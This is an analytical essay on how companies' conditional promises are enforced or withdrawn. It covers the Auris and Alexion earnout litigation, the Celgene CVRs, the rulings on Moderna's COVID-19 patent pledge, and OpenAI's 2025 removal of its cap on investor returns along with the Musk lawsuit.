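Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris in 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash plus earnouts, which were further payments tied to ten milestones. Eight milestones depended on the FDA's 510(k) clearance, the quicker route for a device that resembles one already on the market. The other two depended on sales. Auris had worried that J&J would favour its own surgical robot, Verb, over Auris's iPlatform, so the contract required J&J to treat the Auris robots like its own "priority" devices. It also prohibited J&J from acting in order to avoid an earnout, or from considering the cost of the earnouts in its decisions.

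Within days of completing the purchase, J&J set up a contest between iPlatform and Verb. More than 80 Auris staff had to drop their planned work and prepare an early prototype for seven demanding operations. iPlatform won, and J&J then merged the two projects, moving over 200 Verb employees to the iPlatform team. J&J internally forecast a year's delay. When its chief executive asked why the combined project was valued lower than the two separate ones, the finance chief replied that the valuation improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment".

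J&J also aimed for a more complex operation first, although Auris had planned to get approval for simple ones and then move on to harder ones. In April 2020 it wrote the value of all the milestones down to zero, which produced an accounting gain of about $983.6 million. It told Auris employees that the milestones had been "canceled" and stopped rewarding them for reaching the contract's targets. By the end of 2021 it had shelved iPlatform without submitting it for approval.

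J&J argued that the contract let it weigh ten factors, including safety, competition and profitability, and that these justified each decision. The Court of Chancery disagreed in September 2024, ruling that the factors let J&J choose between reasonable ways of reaching the milestones, but not sacrifice the milestones to other business aims. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that reading. J&J had not put its only comparable priority device, an orthopaedic robot called Velys, through anything similar.

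The sellers lost on one important point, the first milestone. In August 2019 the FDA told the companies that iPlatform couldn't use the 510(k) route for its first approval. It later confirmed that they could use "De Novo" review, meant for new kinds of device. The trial judge had used the duty of good faith to treat De Novo approval as satisfying the first milestone. The Supreme Court reversed this because the contract specified 510(k) and experienced companies could have foreseen that the FDA might choose another route. J&J still had to pursue the later milestones, since De Novo approval would have opened the 510(k) route for those milestones.

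The trial judge had set damages by multiplying each missed payment by the probability of earning it, as the parties had estimated at the time of the merger. This gave $300 million for the first milestone (75% of $400 million) and $600 million for five later ones (80% of a combined $750 million). The appeal removed the $300 million but left the $600 million and about $61 million for fraud. Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm, put the final judgment at approximately $811 million, and interest presumably accounts for most of the rest.

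The fraud claim concerned a different Auris robot. J&J's chief executive described a $100 million milestone as highly certain when J&J knew that a patient had died in a related study and that the FDA was investigating. Fraud law can apply to statements made outside a contract, so this is one of the few parts of the case that might apply to a pledge. But the listener must have relied on the statement and lost money. The trial judge rejected other fraud claims about J&J's promises of vast resources and a "light touch" because she considered those promises mere puffery, and many corporate pledges are at least as vague.

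#### Alexion and Cephalon

In 2018, Alexion agreed to buy Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody drug, for $400 million up front and up to $800 million more if milestones were met. The first milestone payment, $130 million, depended on a successful early clinical study. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, Alexion had to use commercially reasonable efforts to reach every milestone for seven years, judged by what similar companies would do.

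When the sellers complained about the first two years, Alexion argued that it still had five years to reach the milestones. The court rejected this argument in 2021. According to *Earnouts* (2021), a post on DealLawyers.com, the buyer's efforts had to be persistent. Otherwise a buyer could do nothing for years, and the sellers could sue only once it was too late to rescue the drug.

In September 2024 the court found that Alexion owed the $130 million and had also breached its duty to use commercially reasonable efforts by ending development (Paul, Weiss, *Delaware Court of Chancery Finds Pharma Buyer Failed to Use Commercially Reasonable*). In June 2025 it set damages for that breach at more than $180 million. According to Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach of Commercially Reasonable* (2025), the definition of efforts did not allow Alexion to lower the drug's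 priority. The court again weighted the payments by probability, a method that Cleary Gottlieb's *Calculating Pharma Earnout Damages* describes as a framework for later disputes. The award was a little over a quarter of the $670 million face value of the seven remaining milestones.

Cephalon won on a similar clause. When it bought Ception in 2010, it agreed to pay earnouts of up to $400 million for milestones that included regulatory approvals (Cadwalader, *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” in Earn-Out Provisions*). Ception's antibody was meant to treat two conditions, and the sellers alleged that Cephalon had abandoned one of them. The contract defined commercially reasonable efforts by reference to companies with substantially the same resources and expertise. The court therefore asked whether a reasonable company in those circumstances would have continued,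 and found no breach, according to Gibson Dunn (2024). The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in a two-page order that adopted the lower court's reasons (*Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc*, 2025).

*Earnouts* (2024), another DealLawyers.com post, points out that both contracts gave the buyer complete discretion over business decisions, subject to the efforts clause. The opposite results suggest that a buyer may stop work on a product if a sensible competitor would also have stopped, but not merely because its own priorities have changed. This test is fair but hard to apply, because the court has to reconstruct what a hypothetical company would have done years earlier.

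#### Bristol Myers Squibb and the missed date

When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it gave Celgene shareholders cash, stock and one contingent value right for each share. Each right would pay $9 if the FDA approved all three of Celgene's main experimental drugs on time. The deadline was 31 December 2020 for two of them and 31 March 2021 for the third. The FDA approved one of the first two in March 2020 and the third five days before its deadline. But it approved the other, a cancer treatment called Breyanzi, on 5 February 2021, 36 days late. The rights had already lapsed, so Bristol Myers Squibb owed none of the roughly $6.4 billion they could have paid in total.

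UMB Bank, acting as trustee for the holders, sued in a New York federal court. It alleged that Bristol Myers Squibb had submitted an incomplete application and failed to prepare factories for inspection, and so had not made the "diligent efforts" the contract required. The company denied this, and the pandemic had delayed FDA inspections. In September 2024 the judge dismissed the case because the holders had not properly appointed the bank as trustee before it sued, and did not decide whether the company had made diligent efforts. The bank then filed a new suit.

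The contract gave the company an extreme incentive to miss the deadline, whether or not the company acted on it. A few weeks of lost sales from one new drug would cost far less than the $6.4 billion payment. If the payment had fallen by, say, 1% for each day of delay, the holders would have received about $4.1 billion, and the company would have had much less to gain from missing the deadline.

### What courts police and what they leave to the drafter

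Courts can do a good deal about bad faith and inadequate effort. In the Auris case the parties produced over 1.5 million documents, and the sellers could use J&J's own messages to show what it expected to happen to the milestones. But judges don't require success. J&J also missed milestones for the other Auris robot, partly because it spent time trying to persuade the FDA that it didn't need further trials. The trial judge thought J&J's efforts were flawed in hindsight but commercially reasonable, because it was trying to reach the goal. AstraZeneca likewise defeated claims for $275 million in milestone payments from its purchase of the drug company Amplimmune, according to its lawyers, Williams & Connolly.

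A buyer's decision to stop work doesn't always end its duty to pay. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Spotlight* reports that, in a dispute over a milestone payment owed by the drug company Shire, the courts concluded that the sellers had bargained for "a certainty of payment". If a contract makes payment certain, the sellers don't have to prove that the buyer made too little effort.

Courts are much less willing to correct a badly chosen condition. The Auris sellers lost $300 million because their condition used the term "510(k)". In an earlier case, *Cincinnati SMSA v. Cincinnati Bell*, a partner agreed not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by the federal licences then existing. When regulators created a new kind of mobile licence, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to extend the ban to it. Anyone who ties a promise to a technical category faces the same risk. Holmes, Halper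 and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, suggest defining a milestone to include alternative or successor routes. Drafters can do this only for changes they think of, but the court treats even an unlikely event as foreseeable if reasonable parties could have bargained over it.

The drafter also has to consider the size of the penalty, because contract damages normally compensate the injured side and don't punish the other. Suppose a buyer expects to pay $600 million in earnouts if it tries properly, and thinks the sellers have an even chance of winning in court if it doesn't. Its expected damages are $300 million. In the model, L is about the same as G, so p × L is smaller than G unless the sellers are certain to win. Interest, legal fees and a reputation for cheating sellers make breach less attractive, and most buyers want a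 good product to succeed anyway, but damages alone won't deter a buyer that has lost interest in the product.

A contract can change this by making part of the payment due on a fixed date, whether or not the milestone is met, or by returning the product to the sellers if the buyer stops work. It can also require regular progress reports, so that the sellers don't have to sue to find out what is happening. The Auris sellers sued in October 2020 and got their final judgment more than five years later, but they had several hundred million dollars at stake to justify the expense. A hospital that has overpaid for a few thousand doses of Larkfield's drug couldn't afford a case like that, even if it had a contract.

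## Withdrawing a pledge before its condition is met: Moderna's patents

Pledges made only in a press release rarely reach court, because their beneficiaries seldom have enough money at stake to sue. Moderna's patent pledge is an exception. In 2020 the company said it wouldn't enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but in 2022 it changed its position and sued Pfizer and BioNTech, whose joint vaccine sold far more than Moderna's. The two companies replied that Moderna couldn't withdraw its promise while the pandemic continued.

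### The pledge, the update and the lawsuits

On 8 October 2020 Moderna announced that, "while the pandemic continues", it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines intended to fight the disease. It also said it was willing to license the patents after the pandemic. At the time, no COVID-19 vaccine had been authorised in Europe or the United States.

The announcement ended with the kind of disclaimer that American listed companies routinely attach to press releases. Under a 1995 law, shareholders generally can't sue over a prediction that turns out wrong if the company labelled it a "forward-looking statement" and gave meaningful warnings. Moderna listed its position on enforcing and licensing its patents among these statements, and described them all as "neither promises nor guarantees".

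On 7 March 2022, Moderna (2022) published an "updated" pledge never to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies making doses solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries, which could receive donor-funded vaccines through COVAX. In all other countries, it wrote, supply was "no longer a barrier to access". It expected companies there to "respect" its intellectual property and offered them licences on commercially reasonable terms. The update made a temporary pledge permanent for the 92 countries, and Moderna later argued that it retracted the pledge for the rest of the world. It came almost fourteen months before the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over.

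Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in Massachusetts and Düsseldorf on 26 August 2022, and soon afterwards in Britain and other European countries. It said their vaccine, Comirnaty, infringed its patents on messenger RNA, the genetic instructions that both vaccines carry into the body's cells. Moderna asked for money for sales made after the update, but didn't ask the courts to stop sales. The sums could be large, since Comirnaty had reportedly earned over $75 billion worldwide by mid-2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…* (2024).

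### How the High Court read the pledge

Two judges gave judgment in the English case on 2 July 2024. Mr Justice Meade found one of Moderna's two patents valid and infringed, and the other invalid. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore needed the pledge as a defence. Mr Justice Richards considered that defence in the High Court's *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), the first ruling on the pledge anywhere in the world.

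Under British patent law, using an invention infringes the patent only if the owner hasn't consented. Richards therefore had to decide whether Moderna had consented, and for how long.

Moderna first argued that the pledge had never covered Pfizer and BioNTech, because they were already developing their vaccine when it appeared and insisted that they were using their own technology, so Moderna's patents had never been an obstacle to them. Richards disagreed. Moderna had written that other vaccines in development might use its technology, then made its promise to anyone making pandemic vaccines. A company that honestly believes it infringes no valid patent can still be wrong, so it could benefit from the pledge even if it thought it didn't need it.

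The two sides also disagreed about when the pandemic had ended. Moderna said that it ended in each country once a vaccine shortage no longer kept people from getting vaccinated, and so had ended in Britain by July 2021, when clinics were throwing away surplus doses. AstraZeneca's chief executive had also wanted to judge the end of the pandemic country by country. Richards considered a country-by-country end a contradiction in terms, because a pandemic is a worldwide problem. He added that when Moderna made the pledge, nobody knew whether vaccines would work well or whether people would take them, so a reader wouldn't have assumed that a plentiful supply meant the pandemic was over.

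Pfizer and BioNTech said the pandemic had ended on 5 May 2023, when the WHO emergency ended. But the pledge didn't mention the WHO, and Richards found that it gave no way of working out an end date. This was a serious gap, because a manufacturer producing doses every day would need to know exactly when it began to infringe. If he had to choose between the two dates, he would choose May 2023, because it at least marked a worldwide end.

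Richards found that Moderna had been free to withdraw the pledge before the pandemic ended, because its announcement included a paragraph on forward-looking statements. He accepted that this paragraph was largely standard wording meant to protect Moderna from its shareholders, but found that a vaccine maker reading the whole announcement would still see that it covered the patent pledge. He concluded that Moderna had reserved the right to change its mind during the pandemic, and had warned readers not to treat its position as a promise even before it changed its mind.

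Pfizer and BioNTech objected that this made the pledge pointless, because a company would hardly spend large sums on a vaccine if Moderna could sue it the following week. Richards replied that the pledge was still useful, because manufacturers could infer from it that Moderna would probably agree to a binding contract if asked. This answer is weak, because Moderna had said it wanted to remove "any perceived IP barriers", and a manufacturer that still has to negotiate a contract before it can safely build still faces a barrier, although a lower one.

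The update did not use the word "revoke" or declare the pandemic over, but Richards found it clear enough. Moderna had contrasted the 92 countries with the rest of the world, and Richards reasoned that this made sense only if the company now meant to enforce its patents outside those countries. The *Wall Street Journal* had interpreted the update the same way on the day. It quoted Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, asking why the company should go unrewarded once the disease was endemic and vaccine plentiful.

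Richards concluded that a patent owner who says it won't enforce a patent has consented to its use, since a patent is only a right to stop other people from using an invention. Consent can be withdrawn, so Pfizer and BioNTech had permission from 8 October 2020 to 7 March 2022. It would have lasted longer only if they could show that Moderna had given up the right to withdraw it.

### Contract, waiver and estoppel

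Pfizer and BioNTech first argued that Moderna had made a **unilateral contract**, in which one side makes a promise and the other accepts by doing something, without promising anything in return. If someone offers $100 for a lost watch, a person who knows of the offer accepts it by returning the watch to claim the money. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that Moderna had offered not to sue and that they had accepted by making vaccines, which would have bound Moderna until the pandemic ended. Massachusetts law applied because Moderna's head office is there. It requires a contract to have an offer, an acceptance and "consideration", meaning something given in exchange for the promise.

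Richards found none of the three. Moderna had said its statement was neither a promise nor a guarantee, so it wasn't making an offer. The missing end date also suggested this, since parties to a bargain usually settle how long it lasts.

The expert witnesses disagreed about what counts as acceptance. A former chief justice of Massachusetts, testifying for Pfizer and BioNTech, said that a party accepts an offer by doing the requested act while knowing of the offer, whatever its motive. Moderna's expert, who writes a leading treatise on contract law, said that some acts are ambiguous. A person who returns a lost watch may want the reward or may simply be honest, and the circumstances have to show which. Richards preferred this view. Pfizer and BioNTech had begun making their vaccine and signed supply contracts before the pledge, so continuing to make it didn't show that they were accepting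 the offer. For the same reason, they had given Moderna nothing in exchange.

Their second argument was **waiver**, the knowing and deliberate surrender of a right. Under US federal law a waiver can't be revoked, and it takes effect even if nobody paid for it or relied on it. This helped the companies, which had done neither. A retired federal appeals judge testified for them that a patent is a bundle of rights, so Moderna could permanently surrender its right to sue over infringements during the pandemic and keep its right to sue over later ones.

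Donald Chisum, who wrote the standard treatise on US patent law, testified for Moderna. He objected that this would undermine the other legal doctrines that protect people who act on a patent owner's assurances, because those doctrines all require reliance. No US court had decided the question, and Richards found little help in the three earlier patent cases on waiver that Pfizer and BioNTech had identified. He sided with Chisum, though he wrote that better support for the opposing view might have persuaded him. Someone who stops enforcing a patent for a time and then gets the whole right back would not naturally be said to have given anything up for good. The pledge was "at most a temporary forbearance to sue", meaning that Moderna would not bring claims for the time being.

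Richards found that even if the pledge had been a waiver, Moderna could have retracted it until the other side materially changed its position in reliance on it. Moderna would have had to communicate the retraction, but wouldn't have had to give reasonable notice. In any case, a US waiver would have been only a defence in American courts, and couldn't have made consent under British law permanent.

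The obvious doctrine for a broken promise without a contract is promissory estoppel, which stops someone from going back on a promise that another person has reasonably relied on to their detriment. Pfizer and BioNTech originally pleaded several closely related doctrines but dropped them before the trial. They accepted that they were not claiming to have acted on the pledge, and that they had never told Moderna they were relying on it.

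| Argument | What Pfizer and BioNTech needed to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consent under British patent law | Moderna had said it would not enforce its patents | Succeeded, but only up to 7 March 2022 |
| Unilateral contract | Offer, acceptance and something given in exchange | Failed on all three |
| Waiver under US federal law | Moderna had given up a known right for good | Failed; Moderna could have retracted a waiver anyway |
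| Estoppel and implied licence | Reliance on the pledge | Dropped before trial |

To prove reliance, they would have had to show that they knew of the pledge, a point Moderna accepted, and that it changed what they did. Such a change might have been adding a production line, deciding not to ask Moderna for a licence, or agreeing to a lower price because they expected to pay no royalty. They would also have had to show that relying on the pledge was reasonable despite Moderna's warning, and that the retraction left them worse off than if they had never relied on the pledge.

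The dates made it difficult for Pfizer and BioNTech to show that they had relied on Moderna's pledge. By the end of July 2020, more than two months before the pledge, they had chosen their vaccine for large-scale trials, agreed to supply Britain with 30 million doses, and planned to make as many as 1.3 billion by the end of 2021. They also mainly argued that they used their own technology and that Moderna's patents were invalid. A company can believe that and still rely on a rival's promise not to sue, but it would need internal documents to prove that the promise affected its decisions.

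### What the retraction was worth

Claims Journal's *Pfizer, BioNTech Ask UK Court to Overturn Moderna's COVID Vaccine Patent Win* (2025) reported that, under the ruling, Pfizer and BioNTech owed damages on British sales after March 2022. If the pledge had lasted until the end of the WHO emergency, they would have owed nothing on another 424 days of sales. If, to use invented figures, they sold £500 million of vaccine in Britain in that time and a fair royalty was 4%, the retraction would be worth £20 million to Moderna.

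The finding for the earlier period probably mattered less, because Moderna hadn't claimed for any sales before 7 March 2022. But it had reserved the right to argue that damages for later sales should reflect the head start its competitors had gained from infringing earlier. That argument looks much weaker now that the court has found the competitors had Moderna's consent until that date.

If Richards had found a binding contract, he would have had to decide when the pandemic ended, because the damages would have depended on the date. A company that reserves the right to change its mind can therefore leave its ending condition vague at little risk. But the beneficiary can't tell how long the permission would last, even if the company never changed its mind.

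### Contreras's case against taking a pledge back

Two years before the ruling, Contreras argued in *No Take-Backs* that Moderna's lawsuits should fail. He compared the pledge with an open-source licence, which anyone can accept by using the software, without signing anything. American and German courts have enforced such licences. He concluded that a manufacturer that used Moderna's patents had accepted a "public license", and that Moderna could perhaps refuse permission for new patents but couldn't cancel rights it had already granted.

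Richards agreed that a public statement can give permission to a competitor who never signed it or replied to it, but he rejected the claim that the permission was permanent. The comparison with software is weakest on this second point, because open-source licences often state whether the permission can be withdrawn. The Apache licence, for example, describes its patent permission as irrevocable. Moderna had said that its statement was neither a promise nor a guarantee.

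Contreras's second argument was promissory estoppel. If a book collector publicly promises $1,000 for a certain old paperback, and someone buys a copy to bring to him, he has to pay. Contreras conceded that Pfizer would probably have made its vaccine anyway, but thought the pledge needed to be only one of its reasons for doing so. He added that Pfizer would surely have charged a different price if it had expected to pay a royalty, so reliance "should not be hard" to prove.

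The English case didn't test whether Pfizer and BioNTech had relied on the pledge, because they chose not to claim that they had. Their choice is some evidence that reliance was harder to prove than Contreras expected, since they had expensive lawyers and good reason to use a winning argument. They could plausibly have relied on the pledge when setting prices in contracts signed well after October 2020, but it can't have affected the terms they had already agreed by July 2020. And if they believed they owed Moderna nothing, they would have left a royalty out of their prices with or without the pledge.

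He also argued that the update was too vague to be a retraction. Moderna could have written "revoked" or "terminated" but didn't, and Contreras himself had first read the update as an extension for the 92 countries that changed nothing elsewhere. This is fair criticism of the drafting, and it shows that a careful reader could misread the update. But the *Wall Street Journal* understood it as a retraction, and Pfizer and BioNTech, who also knew of the update at the time, could easily have asked Moderna what it meant.

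Contreras thought that the word "pandemic" had to refer to the WHO emergency, because most people use it that way and because many other pandemic pledges ended with a WHO decision. Richards didn't accept this reading, although he preferred the end date it gave to Moderna's. The other pledges arguably weaken Contreras's argument, because their drafters named the WHO when they wanted it to decide, and Moderna could have done the same.

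In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, Contreras (2024) argued that Richards had let a standard paragraph written for investors end the pledge fourteen months early, although it almost certainly played no part in Moderna's thinking about the pledge. He urged other courts not to do the same, warning that companies in computing, transport and agriculture also depend on patent pledges.

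Most of the paragraph was standard press release language, but Moderna had added its position on enforcing its patents to the list of statements the paragraph covered. A lawyer reading it would have seen that it referred to the pledge.

The wording also probably did not decide the case. Without it, Moderna might have made a valid offer, but Pfizer and BioNTech would still not have accepted it, because they were already making the vaccine for their own reasons. The pledge would still have been a temporary forbearance and not a waiver, and ordinary consent would still have been revocable. Given Richards's other findings, Pfizer and BioNTech would probably have lost anyway, because they had not relied on the pledge.

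The wording would do more harm to a company that could prove it had acted because of the pledge, since Moderna would answer that it had warned readers not to place "undue reliance" on its statements. Contreras has a stronger argument here. If a company announces that it wants to remove barriers for vaccine makers, it seems wrong for a paragraph aimed at shareholders to defeat the claims of the few vaccine makers who believed the announcement.

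Moderna attached the same kind of disclaimer to the 2022 update, listing its commitment to the 92 countries among the statements that were neither promises nor guarantees. By Richards's reasoning, a manufacturer supplying those countries would be unwise to rely on the word "never" when deciding to build a factory without first asking for a contract.

### The other courts

After the July 2024 rulings, all three companies said they would appeal. The appeal that the Court of Appeal heard a year later concerned only whether Moderna's patent was valid, and the court dismissed it on 1 August 2025. Klos (2025) reports in *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer* that the pledge trial had by then "concluded". Richards's ruling therefore stands in England, but no higher court has examined his reasoning.

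The Düsseldorf court reached the same end date in March 2025. Pfizer and BioNTech didn't deny using the patent but argued that Moderna's announcement had given them permission until 5 May 2023. The court found that Moderna had revoked the permission on 7 March 2022 through a second press release (Landgericht Düsseldorf, *Patentkammer gibt Klage von Moderna gegen Pfizer/BioNTech statt*, 2025). It ordered the two companies to disclose their sales and profits, and held that they owed compensation and damages. The court's summary of its reasons doesn't mention the disclaimer, which is consistent with the view that Moderna could have retracted the pledge without it. In *Patent pledges in global crises*, vom Feld and Kücking (2025) drew the practical lesson that relying solely on informal public declarations is risky.

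The German ruling is not final, because Pfizer and BioNTech appealed. Klos expected the appeal court to wait for the European Patent Office to rule on the patent; the office's Boards of Appeal had scheduled a hearing for September 2026. If the office revokes the patent, the dispute over the pledge will no longer matter for that patent in Europe. A Dutch court had already found the Dutch part of the patent invalid in December 2023, so there was no infringement for the pledge to excuse.

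The American case could still produce a different ruling on the pledge. It involves similar arguments, but was on hold in July 2024 while the US patent office reviewed two of Moderna's patents. It was still continuing in April 2026, according to Reuters' *CureVac sues Moderna for patent infringement over COVID-19 vaccines* (2026). No American court appears to have ruled on the pledge, and the English judge's view of US waiver law, based on two experts' evidence, doesn't bind American courts. Pfizer and BioNTech gave up any claim of reliance only in the English proceedings, so they may be able to raise it in Massachusetts, though Moderna would surely cite the concession against them.

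### A factory in month three

None of these rulings concerned a company that had invested money because of the pledge. Suppose Larkfield, the invented drug company, announces that it won't enforce its vaccine patents while an outbreak continues. In month three, a small manufacturer called Orrin reads the announcement and spends $60 million on a factory it would not otherwise have built. Orrin begins selling in month nine, and its sales of $10 million a month leave $2.5 million after running costs. In month seventeen, as in Moderna's case, Larkfield retracts the pledge. The outbreak lasts until month thirty-one.

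By the time of the retraction, Orrin has earned back $20 million of its $60 million. If Larkfield makes it stop production, Orrin loses the remaining fourteen months of earnings, or $35 million. If Larkfield asks only for a 5% royalty, as Moderna in effect did by seeking money rather than a ban, Orrin pays $500,000 a month, or $7 million in total. Even if Larkfield had kept its word, Orrin would have been $5 million short when the outbreak ended. Orrin took that risk itself and can't fairly ask Larkfield to cover it.

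On the High Court's reasoning, Orrin's permission would end on the day of the retraction. Pfizer and BioNTech had suggested in their written argument that they should have been given a reasonable time to stop, but Richards answered that Moderna owed them no notice because it had no contract with them. Orrin would have a better argument than Pfizer and BioNTech because it could claim estoppel. In a similar English case, *Tool Metal v Tungsten Electric* (1955), a patent owner that had stopped collecting certain payments from a licensee during the Second World War could start again only after giving reasonable notice.

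Notice gives a business time to sell its stock or finish its orders, but it helps much less if the business has built a factory. Three months' notice of a ban would save Orrin $7.5 million of its $35 million loss. Saving all of it would take fourteen months' notice, which would amount to making Larkfield keep the pledge. Fairness therefore seems to require Larkfield either to leave Orrin's factory alone until the outbreak ends or to pay Orrin what the early retraction cost, which is $35 million for a ban or $7 million for a royalty.

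A company in Pfizer's position has a weaker complaint. If it would have built the same factory anyway, it also pays $7 million more than it expected, but it didn't spend anything because of the pledge. It can still reasonably object to paying royalties on doses it sold at a fixed price while the pledge was in force, since it can't add the royalty to that price afterward. Larkfield could meet that objection by charging royalties only on orders placed after the retraction. Moderna's patent claim began the day after its update, with no exception for earlier orders.

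A duty to pay compensation could also discourage pledges. If Larkfield might owe money to any number of factories it has never heard of, its lawyers may advise it not to make the pledge. It could limit this risk by asking users to register before they invest, so that it knew whom it would have to compensate. Registration would also give Orrin the evidence of reliance that Pfizer and BioNTech lacked. But a company that believes it is using its own technology might not register, for fear that a court would treat registration as an admission that it was using Larkfield's.

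## Changing the promise by changing the company, and who can object

Moderna withdrew its pledge by publishing another statement. A promise in a company's charter or its agreements with investors is harder to undo, but OpenAI undid one in October 2025, when it removed a limit on what its investors could earn.

### The cap on investors' returns

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. For example, a first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

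Few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. OpenAI planned for that case because it thought AGI might create enormous wealth.

The announcement gave no date or event that would end the cap. In November 2023, however, The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. After n increases the multiple would be

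100 × 1.2ⁿ

After ten increases, the $10 million stake could return about 619 times the original amount, or $6.19 billion. After forty, it could return about $1.5 trillion.

A rising cap is also much harder to reach, so the rule change kept the cap but removed much of its effect. Suppose a stake is worth 50 times its cost when the increases begin. If it grows by 30% a year, it takes under three years to reach a fixed cap of 100 times its cost, but almost nine years to reach one that rises by 20% a year. If it grows by 20% a year or less, it never reaches the rising cap, and the nonprofit receives nothing from it.

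### What the nonprofit received

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, which OpenAI valued at $130 billion. That made it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in the country, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. The foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, and it kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

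The nonprofit had exchanged a claim on everything above the caps for a share of the whole company. Suppose the capped claims totaled $1 trillion, a figure invented here because OpenAI never published a total. The old arrangement would then pay the nonprofit more than a 26% stake only if OpenAI was worth more than $1 trillion ÷ 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion. If every cap had risen by 20% a year for ten years, that threshold would be about $8.4 trillion.

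| Value shared out | Nonprofit's part with fixed caps | With caps after ten increases | With a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

These sums leave out the warrant and the new share sales that will shrink the foundation's percentage. Still, they show that the nonprofit gained in moderately successful outcomes and lost in the extreme ones that OpenAI had designed the cap for.

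OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the change in a letter to employees in May 2025. He argued that a capped structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that many companies were competing to build it. Investors were also pressing for ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had reserved the right to cut its planned investment sharply if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

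The foundation can also sell shares to pay for grants now, whereas its old claim might never have paid anything. In 2024 the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million. WTOP reported that it committed $25 billion to health research and protection against the risks of AI as it restructured, without setting a time frame, and that in early 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year. At that rate it would take 25 years to give away the $25 billion.

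Former OpenAI employees, law professors and others had objected in an April 2025 open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. They argued that the caps and the nonprofit's control existed to protect the public if OpenAI succeeded. They were right about the cap's purpose, and a 26% stake is a poor substitute for it if AI does create wealth on that scale. OpenAI's best answer is probably that the yearly increases had already made the cap much weaker, though OpenAI was responsible for those increases too.

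Unlike most beneficiaries of a pledge, the nonprofit had to agree to the change. But nearly all the directors who agreed on its behalf also sat on the board of the company that wanted the cap removed. The two state attorneys general were the only outsiders who could in practice have stopped the change.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. In most American states the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces this duty on the public's behalf. A private trust has named beneficiaries who can sue if the trustee misuses their money. A charity usually benefits a large and shifting group, such as the sick or the poor of a city, and if any of them could sue, it might spend much of its money defending lawsuits. The purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit is to benefit "all of humanity", so by this reasoning almost no individual member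 of the public can sue to enforce it.

There are exceptions. A charity's directors can usually sue, because they are responsible for its assets. California also allows its attorney general to let a private person sue in the state's name. Donors generally can't enforce the purpose of a gift unless they kept the right to do so.

Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California's because it operated there and held assets in the state. Completing the restructuring against their wishes would have invited a lawsuit from a state with the power to unwind it. This gave the two officials a strong bargaining position, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object in return for several conditions. Delaware published these terms:

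- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee remains part of the foundation and can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, including the chair of the safety committee.
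- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

California also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state. Neither official restored the cap.

Delaware's list gives no end date for the terms and doesn't specify how much notice OpenAI must give. Advance notice lets the state prepare an objection, but doesn't give it the right to approve the change. The terms are still much firmer than a press release, because OpenAI would be breaking an assurance to an official who can take it to court. But enforcement depends on one office in each state. Voters may elect someone less interested in AI to that office, and the public can't enforce the terms if the office does nothing.

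### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk had a better claim to be heard than most members of the public because he co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million through an intermediary. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had misused assets dedicated to a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and unfairly profited at his expense (unjust enrichment). He also sued Microsoft. California's attorney general declined to join the case.

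Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He argued that OpenAI's leaders had broken an understanding that the company would remain a nonprofit for the public good. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no binding agreement required it to do so, and that it needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise, as International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reported.

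On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided between these accounts. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed all his claims.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), any harm to him had to occur after August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for a third. He testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI argued that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed.

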